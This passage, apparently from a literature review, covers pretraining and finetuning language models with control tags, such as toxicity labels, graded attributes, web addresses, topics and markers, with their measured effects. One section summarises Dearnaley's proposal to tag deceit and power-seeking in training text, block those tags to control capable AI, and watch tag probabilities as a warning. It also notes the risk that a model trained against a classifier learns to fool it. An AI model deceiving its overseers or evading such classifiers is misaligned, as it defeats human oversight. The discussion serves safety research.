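Most of the benefit appeared only when the label preceded the prompt. At 8.3 billion parameters, the label cut the chance of toxic output by 69.5%, while replacing toxic samples cut it by 19.6%. The markers that Gehman and colleagues added to GPT-2 after pretraining had a much weaker effect. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to timing alone, but its direction agrees with the late-finetuning results of Korbak and colleagues.

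More precise scores made the labels less effective. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the two fixed values with Perspective's rating to two decimal places, toxicity in the smallest setup fell by 7% instead of 36%. A label like "0.67" appears on far fewer samples than "0.5", so the model may have too little data to learn what each number means.

Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested the common worry that a model trained without toxic text cannot recognise toxicity. Deleting 2.5% of the documents lowered a small model's scores on detecting offensive posts by 8%. When they instead replaced toxic samples with clean ones, detection improved by 2.5% on average, slightly more than it did with labels. Researchers returned to this question in 2025 and 2026, using harmfulness tags in larger models.

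Google added toxicity control tokens to a fraction of the pretraining documents for PaLM 2 (2023). According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, this was enough to reduce toxicity drastically. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews how developers document their training data, found that Google had described the method too briefly for others to reproduce. Google named Perspective as the classifier but did not give the threshold or the length of text it rated.

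The PaLM 2 result is compatible with the finding of Korbak and colleagues that feedback has to be present throughout pretraining, although the survey contrasts the two. The late-finetuning experiment varied when tags were introduced, and a developer who labels only a small share of the documents can still spread those documents over the whole run. Prabhumoye and colleagues left 65% of their samples unlabelled in their most successful setup, though labelling more of the non-toxic samples did improve the results.

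### Descriptions and graded scales

A single pair of labels is limiting, and two other projects from 2023 gave users more settings. Both started from models that had already been pretrained, which saves a great deal of computing. The first objection from a reader of *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, a forum post by Korbak's team, was that tagging a corpus and training from scratch looks like it takes much more computing than finetuning. The reply was that a small, fast scoring model needs only a fraction of the computing used for pretraining, and that many training runs can share the same labels.

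Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, described a project at LAION, an organization that publishes open datasets and models. The project puts descriptive tags and a short synopsis before each training example, much as fan fiction sites label their stories. A finetuned language model writes the tags and synopsis after reading up to about 2,000 words of text. Anyone can read these tags, which Rallio argues makes them easier to audit than the private scoring models that companies use.

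Despite the name, the released models were existing base models that had been trained further. Two of them, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were trained on about 2 million examples of 2,048 tokens, and one with 20 billion parameters was trained on about 600,000. Rallio gives a toy example in which different tags produce a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot, but reports no measurements. A synopsis can specify far more than a "good" token can, but it describes the whole example, so it does not indicate which sentence should contain what.

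SteerLM uses numerical grades instead. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, started from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations in which people had rated each answer. They chose seven properties, including quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity, and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. The method then has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict the grades from a question and its answer.
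2. This model grades the answers in other datasets, and regrades the original ones to even out differences between human raters.
3. A second model learns to write answers from the question and a line of grades such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Its loss is −log p(answer | grades, question).
4. The second model writes new answers with quality set to 9, the first model grades them, and the second trains on the results with the grades they actually received.

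Both GPT-4 and twelve human volunteers rated the 43-billion-parameter model slightly above ChatGPT 3.5. To find out how much the grades contributed, Dong and colleagues compared versions of the model on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Finetuning on the Open Assistant data without grades reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's score, and adding the human grades raised this to 96.2%. Using only the 3,400 best answers reached 98.1%, so the model probably gained little from the bad ones. Predicted grades raised the score to 102.7%. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, and the final model's answers were 60% longer than ChatGPT's.

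The evidence that users can steer with the grades is thinner. Dong and colleagues took the openings of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, and varied only the toxicity grade:

| Toxicity grade | Average toxicity of the reply (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The order is right, but even the highest grade produced mostly civil replies. For humor there were two sample questions. Asked to tell a joke, the model told one at grade 9 and answered "I don't know any jokes" at grade 6 or lower. If humor increased gradually with the grade, grade 6 should have produced a mildly funny answer. The change was more gradual when the model was asked for a good way to spend a day. It added one cheeky remark to its list at grade 6 and gave only a cheesy line at grade 9.

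Follow-up work identified a reason for weak control. *SteerLM*'s loss rewards the model for predicting existing answers, and nothing in it checks whether a new answer has the requested grades. *HelpSteer2* (2024) adds such a check. The model writes several answers to a question, a separate model estimates how well each fits the grades, and a further loss moves the first model toward the distribution that these estimates imply:

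p(answer | grades, question) ∝ p(answer | question) × p(grades | answer, question)

Before that, *HelpSteer* (2023) had applied the original recipe to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with grades from 0 to 4. In a reimplementation in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), the trained model drifted far from its starting model and ended with very high perplexity. The reimplementation trained on answers sampled from the starting model instead of existing datasets, so the original recipe may not have this problem. Castillo and colleagues later finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with grades in this format, as a baseline for their own method.

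### The case for controlling much more capable models

Dearnaley (2023) made the boldest case for tags in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Based on the results of Korbak and colleagues, Dearnaley expects that tags could keep AI systems under control up to about human-level capability.

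Dearnaley argues that a model infers from the context which kind of writer to imitate, so a prompt that asks for an honest assistant can lose its effect as the conversation goes on. If every deceitful sentence in the corpus carried a "deceit" tag, the model would learn in detail what deceit looks like, and a program that blocks the tag should keep the model from imitating deceitful writers. This requires a classifier that finds deceit in human writing. Dearnaley considers building one much easier than catching a highly intelligent AI in a lie, because the people who wrote the old web pages were not trying to fool the classifier.

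The proposal extends to tags for power-seeking, criminality and individual emotions. A developer could allow anger in fiction and block it in a customer service bot. The program could also read the probability of the "deceit" tag before setting it to zero. A sudden rise would warn the developer that the conversation is pushing the model toward lying, even though the tag never appears.

The experiments support only part of Dearnaley's argument. The 124-million-parameter model still produced toxic replies to some prompts with "bad" blocked, although Dearnaley writes that blocking the tag would prevent any badly behaved character from ever appearing. On personal data, tagging from the start had an advantage over later finetuning of a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, not the roughly tenfold advantage Dearnaley credits it with. The classifier may be the harder problem, because an insult or a phone number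 is visible in the text, but a lie depends on what the writer believed, which often can't be determined from the text.

Several readers who replied under the post were enthusiastic. One argued that tags reverse a common worry about optimization, because more training should sharpen the model's grasp of what each tag means. Others raised objections:

- **The switch works both ways.** A model that knows "bad" can produce it on request, so a software bug or stolen weights could turn it on. Dearnaley agreed that releasing the weights of a model with a "criminality" tag would be unwise, and suggested training a copy in which the tag is permanently off. Such a copy would be poor at writing crime fiction.
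- **A model that cannot write bad text may be unable to warn about it.** Dearnaley answered that the classifier must distinguish doing something from mentioning it. The sentence *Alice said "Bob is lying!"* should not get a "deceit" tag if Alice really said so. Scrubadub, which flags any name, is far from making distinctions of this kind.
- **Someone has to tag the whole corpus.** One reader doubted that this was possible before GPT-4. Another proposed volunteers, on the model of Wikipedia, with language models suggesting labels for people to check.

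Dearnaley worries that classifying a model's output and penalising deceit during training may teach the model to fool the classifier, whereas labelling existing text gives it no reason to. Dearnaley called the labelling approach a research direction, not a finished solution, and suggested trying it first by finetuning on a small dataset, since only organizations that can pretrain models from scratch could afford the full version.

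## 2025: web addresses as prefixes, and training without them at the end

Labelling every sentence with a classifier takes computing power, but a web page already comes with a label, its address. Keskar and colleagues used addresses in CTRL to control what the model wrote. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, mainly wanted a better general-purpose model from the same amount of text. Such a model has to work on prompts without an address, so they left the addresses out of the last tenth of training. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

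### How MeCo works

The tag is the domain name of the site, without the rest of the address. A Wikipedia article about Bill Gates therefore starts with "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and an empty line, and then the article follows. Training has two phases:

1. For the first 90% of training, every document has its tag in front, and the loss is −log p(document | address).
2. For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents have no tags, and the loss is −log p(document).

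Gao and colleagues masked out the address tokens, so the first loss has no term for the address. The model still learns what the addresses mean because its predictions of the text depend on them. In early trials, also training the model to predict the addresses slightly lowered test scores.

The cooldown continues the same run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, keeps falling on its original schedule, so the total computation stays the same. Several documents share a training sequence of 8,192 tokens, but the model processes each one without access to the others, so each address affects only its own document.

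### The same scores with less data

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They scored each model on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with five solved examples in the prompt and no address. After 160 billion tokens, the average was 55.7 with standard training and 56.7 with MeCo. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo got there with 33% less data. The team repeated the comparison with other model sizes and with two less strictly filtered web collections, RefinedWeb and C4:

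| Parameters | Training text | Standard | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | DCLM, 80 billion tokens | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb, 160 billion tokens | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.6 billion | C4, 160 billion tokens | 50.5 | 51.6 |

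The team trained each model only once, so MeCo's lead in all six comparisons is stronger evidence than any single gap. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of one standard run with three different sets of data. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1, but this excludes any variation from the first nine tenths of training.

The gain in the main experiment was also uneven. MeCo gained 5.2 points on OpenBookQA, a science test, and 3.3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. These two of the ten tests account for 85% of the overall gain. MeCo scored lower than standard training on three tests. The standard model's score on OpenBookQA fell from 50.2 after 48 billion tokens to 46.0 at the end, so this test can move by several points without any change of method. The 33% figure is best read as a rough estimate.

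MeCo improved the model's test scores but not its ability to predict untagged text. The MeCo model's perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens.

### What the address contributes

An address could help because its words describe the page, or simply because it marks which pages belong together. Gao and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the tag and training the 1.6-billion-parameter model again:

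| Tag | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Domain name (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Ending of the domain name | org | 56.2 |
| Domain name for the 2% most frequent sites only | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

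The model did just as well when a random string replaced each site's address. Every page from Wikipedia had the same string, but its spelling had no connection with encyclopedias, so grouping pages by site seems to be enough. Tagging only pages from the most frequent 2% of sites, which supply 65% of the documents, produced a smaller gain than tagging every page, so tagging the smaller sites helps too.

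Grouping documents by generated topic worked about as well as grouping them by source. An 8-billion-parameter language model generated each topic, a phrase of two or three words, from up to 1,024 tokens of the document. This took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model, so the team did it only for the comparison. Most rows in the table differ by a few tenths of a point and come from single runs, so their exact order means little.

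Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons why grouping helps. The model may learn which groups contain useful text and learn more from them. Or the groups may help it organise what it learns, even if it doesn't learn which groups are more useful. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

The spelling of a tag matters more for steering than for speeding up learning. A user can make up an address such as "star-facts.com" and expect the model to connect it with similar addresses, but a model trained with random strings as tags could not connect a new random string with anything it had learned. Two kinds of tag can therefore speed up learning equally but give users different amounts of control. Experiments from later in 2025 compare tags on both learning speed and control.

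### Steering with real and invented addresses

The model still responded to addresses after a cooldown on 16 billion tokens without them. Gao and colleagues designed an address to suit each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations. They did not try alternatives. Putting these addresses before the prompts raised MeCo's average score from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8.

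Two real addresses had larger effects when the team removed the five solved examples from the prompt, leaving only the question and the address. They were factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 4chan.org, a message board known for offensive posts. The table gives MeCo's scores on four tests.

| Test | No address | 4chan.org | factmonster.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
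| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, the choice of site changed the score by 7.3 points. A model that imitates a message board will give some of the wrong answers people post there, even if it could answer correctly. Gao and colleagues credit the invented factquizmaster.com with a gain of about six points on this kind of question in their introduction, but their results show a gain of that size for the real factmonster.com. The only evidence for the invented addresses is the half-point average gain. The comparison of the two real sites also has no results for the standard model, which saw many addresses in its training text and may also respond to them.

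To measure harmful output, Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model and scored them with Detoxify, the classifier that Korbak and colleagues had used. They compared texts generated without a prompt to texts generated with en.wikipedia.org as the prompt. The Wikipedia address reduced toxicity in both models, but more in MeCo. Gao and colleagues describe the reduction as several-fold compared with the standard model without an address.

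These samples were generated from the address alone, with no other text that could counter its effect. In the tests by Gehman and colleagues, a short prompt removed most of the advantage of CTRL's Wikipedia code. MeCo has had no comparable test in which a Wikipedia address precedes a hostile prompt.

### What the cooldown repairs

Without a cooldown, MeCo would produce a poor general-purpose model. Gao and colleagues trained one model with an address on every document throughout training. On prompts without an address, it averaged 50.3, more than five points below standard training. The score fell most on CommonsenseQA, from 64.8 to 37.2. Part of the problem is probably that the model had never seen a document that began without an address, so the format of the test was unfamiliar.

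A cooldown of 10% of the training tokens raised the average to 56.7. Extending it to 20% made almost no difference (56.8), and extending it to 30% lowered the average to 56.2. Spreading the same 10% of untagged text over the whole run instead of saving it for the end gave 56.4, so most of the improvement comes from including some untagged text, and its position matters less.

These scores all come from prompts with five solved examples. Such prompts are long and make it fairly obvious what kind of text should follow. Higuchi and colleagues found that tags can do harm when the prompt is short and gives the model less context.

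### A language with hidden rules

Nobody knows exactly what a web address reveals about a page, so Higuchi and colleagues generated strings with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. Each string starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, a program replaces every symbol with two or three new ones. The symbols at the last level are the string's 32 to 243 tokens.

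At each level, the program picks one of two sets of rules at random and uses it throughout the string. The tags give some or all of these five choices, but even all five do not determine the string, because a set of rules can include several replacements for the same symbol. A neutral token takes the place of any missing tag, so every input has the same layout.

A smaller example, adapted from one by Higuchi and colleagues, has two levels. At the first level, the start symbol becomes two blocks, A then B or B then A, and the tag gives the order. At the second level, A becomes 00 or 111 with equal probability, and B becomes 01 or 101 with equal probability.

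| Tag | Possible strings |
|---|---|
| A first | 0001, 00101, 11101, 111101 |
| B first | 0100, 01111, 10100, 101111 |

Suppose a prompt is a single 0. Half of the strings in each row begin with 0, so this token gives no information about the order. The next token must be 0 if A comes first and 1 if B comes first. Without the tag, the best prediction is 50% for each, which gives a loss of 0.69. Adding the tag makes the next token certain and reduces the loss to 0.

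The first two tokens make the tag unnecessary, because only strings with A first begin with 00 or 11, and only strings with B first begin with 01 or 10. But a model without the tag has to infer the order from those tokens. If it gets this wrong after 00, it may add a second A block and write 00111, which is not valid under either order.

Tags give a model less practice at this kind of inference. When the tag "A first" comes before the string, the model can predict well without learning what 00 implies about the order.

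### What the probes found

Higuchi and colleagues tested whether the models had inferred the hidden choices by using probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. They froze the language model, averaged its activations over five neighboring tokens and trained one linear classifier for each choice. They counted a result as correct only if every classifier involved was right, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time for one choice and about 3% of the time for all five.

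After five tokens, the probes did about as well as guessing on the models trained with three or five tags, and notably better on the model trained without tags. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, but the models' completions followed the same pattern.

Those completions were nearly always wrong when the models trained with three or five tags were given only five tokens. Accuracy depended on how much the tags had revealed. A model trained with a single tag completed 80% of the strings correctly from five tokens, compared with 81% for the model trained without tags. From ten tokens, the model trained with three tags completed 88% correctly, ahead of the 83% without tags, while the model trained with all five completed 74%. From 50 tokens, the models trained with one or three tags led the model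 without tags by only two or three points, and the model trained with five had no lead.

The models' losses on untagged strings were almost identical, even at the sixth token, which is hard to reconcile with this account. A model that almost always completes strings wrongly must give valid strings very little probability, and this should normally raise its loss. The choice of prompts in the completion test may explain the discrepancy. They came from a looser grammar that can mix both sets of rules within one level, which the training strings never do. Part of the failure may therefore come from unfamiliar prompts, in which case the drop from 81% to 0% would overstate how badly tags affect completions of ordinary ones.

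### Whether a cooldown solves the problem

The grammar experiments mixed untagged strings in throughout training instead of ending with a cooldown. The share of untagged text was five times that in MeCo and still did not prevent the problem, so a small share may not be enough. A cooldown might still work better than mixing, because the model's last updates would then all train it to predict without tags.

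The best evidence on natural text comes from *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), which tested both short and long prompts. The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and averaged the scores on nine tests. One model followed the MeCo recipe. Another had full addresses on 90% of the text and empty tags on the remaining 10%, with the two mixed throughout training.

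| Training | Question only | With five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Addresses, then a cooldown | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| Addresses, with untagged text mixed in | 46.9 | 47.8 |

The mixed recipe hardly helped on short prompts and gained about a point on long ones, which is consistent with the grammar study. In the later *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues repeated the mixed recipe with three random seeds and averaged 47.7 on long prompts, so that gain is probably real. The model with the cooldown did half a point worse than standard training on short prompts and no better on long ones. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi failed to reproduce MeCo's advantage, and suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may be responsible.

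Both results are far milder than the collapse in the grammar experiments, probably because even a short question in English reveals its subject and style. Neither test measures whether a model can infer the source of a text, so they cannot show that a cooldown restores this ability. Adding a cooldown to the grammar experiment and repeating the probes would test this directly.

With mixing, a developer can stop the run at any point and use the model without tags, whereas a MeCo model needs its cooldown first. Gao and colleagues had to run a separate cooldown for every intermediate model they tested.

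### Tags in a large production model

In 2026, the company StepFun used tags to train a model more than twenty times as large as the largest MeCo model. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes pretraining on 17.6 trillion tokens, with a string before each example giving its type, language, domain and source. StepFun added the string to make learning more efficient, and cites MeCo and *Beyond URLs* as reasons to expect this.

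Gao and colleagues excluded the tags from MeCo's loss from the first step, but StepFun did so only after about 3.8 trillion tokens, a little over a fifth of pretraining. Because the tags come before the text, the model learns from predicting them which tags are common and which occur together, for example that a certain source usually publishes in Chinese. It does not learn from this to recognise a source from a passage, which was the weak point in the grammar study.

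The direct saving from masking is probably small. A 20-token string at the start of a 4,096-token sequence would make up about 0.5% of the positions, though its share would be larger for short documents. StepFun marks the switch on its training curve, which helps readers interpret the curve because the loss covers different tokens before and after that point.

StepFun reports no comparison with a model trained without the string, so the size of any benefit is unknown. StepFun's published comparisons cover attention design, training data filtering and reinforcement learning. It also doesn't describe a cooldown on untagged text.

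StepFun does not measure steering either. Its evaluations cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge, long documents and tasks that require tools, but none tests whether changing the type, language, domain or source in the string changes what the model writes.

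## 2025 to 2026: which tags speed up learning and which ones steer

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, NeurIPS 2025) compared how several kinds of tag affect learning speed and steering under the same conditions. The tags that helped the model learn were not the ones that steered it best.

### Addresses, quality scores and topics

Every training sequence began with a tag enclosed between two new tokens. The tag contained a full web address, a quality score rounded to a whole number, a topic and format such as "Health, Knowledge Article", or a combination of these. A tenth of the sequences had an empty tag. The tests also used an empty tag, so the scores below show what the models had learned in training, without any help from a tag in the prompt.

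| Tag in training | Question only | With five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| No tag or markers | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty markers | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Address, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| All of them | 46.2 | 46.0 |

No other tag improved scores on longer prompts as much as addresses did. On those prompts, the model trained with addresses scored as well after 60 billion tokens as the standard model did after 100 billion. Its training loss also fell faster from the start, which did not happen with quality scores or topics.

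Using a second tag along with the address removed the gain. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi suggest that the tags give conflicting signals, because the groups of pages a model infers from addresses may not match the fixed categories. These are single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but combinations are still worth testing before a large run such as the one for *Step 3.5 Flash*, which combined four kinds of tag.

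Putting a suitable tag before each test question raised the average score by 0.8 points for the model trained with topics and formats, 0.5 for the one trained with addresses and 0.4 for the one trained with quality scores. On CommonsenseQA, the tag "Social Life, Knowledge Article" raised the topic model's score from 42.6 to 46.0. The standard model scored 45.1 without any tag, so the topic model beat it by only 0.9 points.

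### Classifier-free guidance

Setting a tag has whatever strength the model learned to give it. To make the effect stronger, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. A program runs the model twice for every token, once with the tag and once with an empty one. It then extrapolates from the untagged prediction towards the tagged one:

guided p(next token) ∝ p(next token | text) × [p(next token | text, tag) / p(next token | text)]^γ

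The exponent γ sets how strongly the tag affects the prediction. At 0 the tag has no effect, at 1 the formula gives the ordinary tagged prediction, and above 1 it exaggerates whatever the tag changes.

Suppose only two words can follow "Caesar died because of his". Without a tag, the model gives "ambition" 80% and "clothes" 20%. With a fashion tag, it gives each 50%. At γ = 1.5, the weights are 0.8 × (0.5/0.8)^1.5 = 0.395 for "ambition" and 0.2 × (0.5/0.2)^1.5 = 0.791 for "clothes". Dividing each weight by their sum gives 33% for "ambition" and 67% for "clothes".

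| γ | "ambition" | "clothes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The tag multiplies the odds of "clothes" by four, and guidance raises that factor to the power γ. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(tag | text and next token), so the formula has the same form as the one Krause and colleagues used to control GPT-2. They needed a second, smaller model for the ratio, but here one model can supply both predictions because it was trained with and without tags.

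High values of γ are risky because they favor words with a large ratio, even very unlikely words. If a tag raises a word's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000. At γ = 2 the word's weight becomes 0.000001 × 1,000² = 1, about as much as all the other words combined if the tag hardly changes their probabilities.

The paper's samples show this. The prompt was "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and the tag was "Fashion & Beauty, Personal Blog". At γ = 0, the model wrote that Caesar wanted to become king. At γ = 1, it gave a political reason and then moved on to what Romans wore. At γ = 2, it blamed Caesar's taste in makeup, and at γ = 4, too much jewelry. A strong tag can evidently pull the text away from the continuation the prompt suggests, but in these samples it also made the explanation false.

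### How well the topic tags steered

The team used prompts about health and history, such as "Common causes of balance problems in older people include", and GPT-4o rated the 64-token continuations from 1 to 10. The table shows how much the average rating rose when the team used guidance with a fitting tag, at γ = 1.5, instead of generating without a tag. The team also tried guidance on the standard model, which was trained without tags but can read them as ordinary text.

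| Tag | Health, tags in training | Health, standard model | History, tags in training | History, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | +0.51 | +0.14 | +1.03 | +1.57 |
| Topic and format | +1.06 | −0.09 | +1.80 | +0.85 |
| Quality score | +0.49 | −0.28 | +1.09 | +1.52 |

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi conclude that training with tags makes a model more steerable. Their figures support this best for the topic-and-format tag, the only one where guidance helped the model trained with tags more than the standard model in both subjects. On history, guidance with an address or a quality score helped the standard model more.

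The ratings are also noisy, so a difference of half a point means little. The team rated the standard model's untagged health texts three times, once for each row of the table, and the averages ranged from 7.75 to 8.37.

A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o rated the text for coherence, correctness, plausibility and relevance to the prompt, but not for whether it matched the tag. The prompts were already about health or history, so the ratings show only that a fitting tag can improve a continuation. The evidence that a tag can change the subject comes from sample outputs. Continuing "Paris is known for", the model wrote about universities under an education tag and about music under an entertainment tag. Given the web address of a medical news site, it listed discoveries supposedly made in Paris, including insulin and X-rays, which were actually discovered in Toronto and Würzburg. Format tags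 had a subtler effect than topic tags.

### Finer labels do speed up learning

Less than a year later, *Beyond URLs*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, overturned the finding that quality scores don't speed up learning. Fan and a partly different team repeated the experiment with more detailed labels and also tried placing each tag after the text. The results are again averages over nine tests, and standard training scored 46.7.

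| Tag | Possible values | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Practically unlimited | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, coarse | 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, fine | 25 to 50 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 576 pairs | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | Free phrases, such as "video games, forum thread" | 47.3 | 47.3 |

A model trained with the fine quality score before the text matched the standard model's final result after 60 billion tokens, as did a model trained with the address. With fine topic and format tags, this took 80 billion tokens. Fan and colleagues used three random seeds for every setting that beat standard training, so these gains of around half a point are more reliable than those in the first paper.

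The two papers agree once you account for the quality score each one used. The first paper's rounded score could take only three values, because FineWeb-Edu has no pages below 3. The fine version is the same score multiplied by ten before rounding down. The same small model produced both versions, so comparing them isolates the effect of a more detailed score.

"Fine" here means finer than another version of the same tag. It can't simply mean having many values, since 26 levels of quality helped and 576 pairs of topic and format didn't. Better labelling may explain some of the gain from fine topics, because a language model with 8 billion parameters wrote them, while small classifiers chose the coarse ones.

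More detailed tags helped only up to a point. A model given both the address and the fine-grained quality score learned faster at first but ended up performing about the same as one trained without tags.

Fan and colleagues also tested the parts of the address separately. The opening "https://" scored 46.6, the site name 47.2, and the rest of the address 46.9. The rest of the address lowered the training loss almost as fast as the full address did, probably because it often contains words from the headline, which the model can copy. A lower loss on tagged text is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned. The site name scored half a point lower than the full address, whereas Gao and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two in MeCo.

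### Tags after the text, and tokens without a meaning

A tag at the end turns labelling into an extra exercise. The loss becomes:

loss = −log p(text) − log p(tag | text)

To do well on the second term, the model has to keep track of what kind of text it has read. The best tags in this position saved about 20% of the training tokens, less than the best tags in front did.

Here the coarse quality score worked better than the fine one. The model trained on fine scores learned to predict them accurately, so the task was not too hard. But probes trained on the two models' activations identified a document's topic less accurately in the model with fine scores. Fan and colleagues suspect that this model had specialised too much in predicting quality.

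The team also tested a tag with no content. They put the same five new tokens, called meta-tokens, in front of 90% of the sequences, and the average rose to 47.1. Because the model reads from left to right, its activations at these tokens can't depend on the text that follows, but later positions can vary in how much weight, or attention, they give the tokens. On synthetic documents, the pattern of attention to the five tokens differed between low, medium and high quality, but not clearly between topics or formats. The model had apparently learned to use the tokens to distinguish text by quality, without being given any quality labels.

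Neither method gives a user anything to set, because a tag at the end comes too late and the meta-tokens never change.

### Whether finer labels also steer better

*Beyond URLs* doesn't test steering, so it doesn't show whether finer-grained tags steer better. The closest evidence suggests they don't, since Prabhumoye and colleagues' toxicity labels worked much less well with two decimal places, perhaps because each value had fewer examples.

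Free phrases may avoid this problem, because "video games" and "board games" share a word and the model can apply what it learned from one to the other. One could test this by applying guidance to a model trained with the 576 pairs and to one trained with free phrases.

### Tags for the country of a news story

In *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 31 models on English-language news from 17 countries. Each model had 0.5 or 1 billion parameters and was trained on 41.9 billion tokens. Articles began with their web address, country and continent. A single model trained on these tagged articles from all four continents predicted each region's news about as well as a model trained on that region alone.

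For one additional pair of models with a different architecture, the team reports perplexity with and without tags at test time:

| Training | Tested with tags | Tested without tags |
|---|---|---|
| With tags | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without tags | 9.85 | 9.97 |

The model trained with tags outperformed the standard model only when it was given tags, which matches what Higuchi and colleagues found with artificial grammars. Without tags it did worse than the standard model, although the team's single-continent models showed almost no such gap.

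The address alone worked at least as well as all three tags together. About 43% of the addresses contain a country code, so a separate country tag often repeats information already in the address. Tags could not replace missing data, since leaving out a continent's articles made predictions worse with or without them.

A later version of the paper adds models with 3 billion parameters and a steering test of 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country. For example, a two-year kindergarten program is usually called "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. The model gets each question twice, with tags for a different country each time, and succeeds if it favors the right answer both times.

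At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with tags succeeded on 7.8% of the questions and the one trained without them on 6.0%. At 3 billion, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%, so size mattered far more than training with tags. Both models had the tags in the prompt, so most of the control came from reading the country's name there, which was easy because the prompts also named the country in a plain sentence. Qwen2.5-3B, a public model outside the experiment, improved by 25.3 percentage points when the team added the tags to its prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore show that training with tags clearly helps prediction but helps steering only a little, at least with tags that any model can read.

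### Tags that the model fills in itself

In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) added tags during finetuning. Their 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere had gone through ordinary pretraining, so this is post-hoc steering. The finetuning data had 2.7 million examples in 23 languages, and the team used 90 tags, which they call markers, for properties such as quality, length, style, format, subject and task. They took the tags from existing information about the datasets where they could and used a language model to supply many of the others.

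In training, the tags appear after the question and again before the answer:

loss = −log p(all tags | question, some tags) − log p(answer | question, all tags)

The team removed every tag from the question in half of the examples and a random half of the tags in the rest, so the model had to learn to fill in the missing ones, which is a form of self-conditioning. When the team skipped the step of removing every question tag, the model learned to copy tags but not to infer them. It inferred the right subject for only 3% of new questions, compared with 75% for the normal recipe. Even with the normal recipe, the model inferred the right task only 54% of the time and the right format 47% of the time.

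Inferred tags still improved the answers. GPT-4o rated them better than those of the language model Gemma 2 9B in 37.8% of cases, compared with 32.1% for a model finetuned on the same data without tags. In subjects that were rare in the training data, the gain was 9.1 points.

Setting a tag by hand gave much stronger control. The table shows results for questions with a word limit. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the model's answer over a reference answer.

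| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned without tags, limit stated in words | 36.6% | 14.4% |
| Finetuned with tags, limit stated in words | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Finetuned with tags, limit set by a length tag | 1.3% | 21.2% |

The last figure slightly overstates how well the tag controls length, because the limits were in words and the tag specified the same number of tokens. An English text of 199 tokens usually has about 150 words, so a model's output can run well past 199 tokens and still stay under 199 words.

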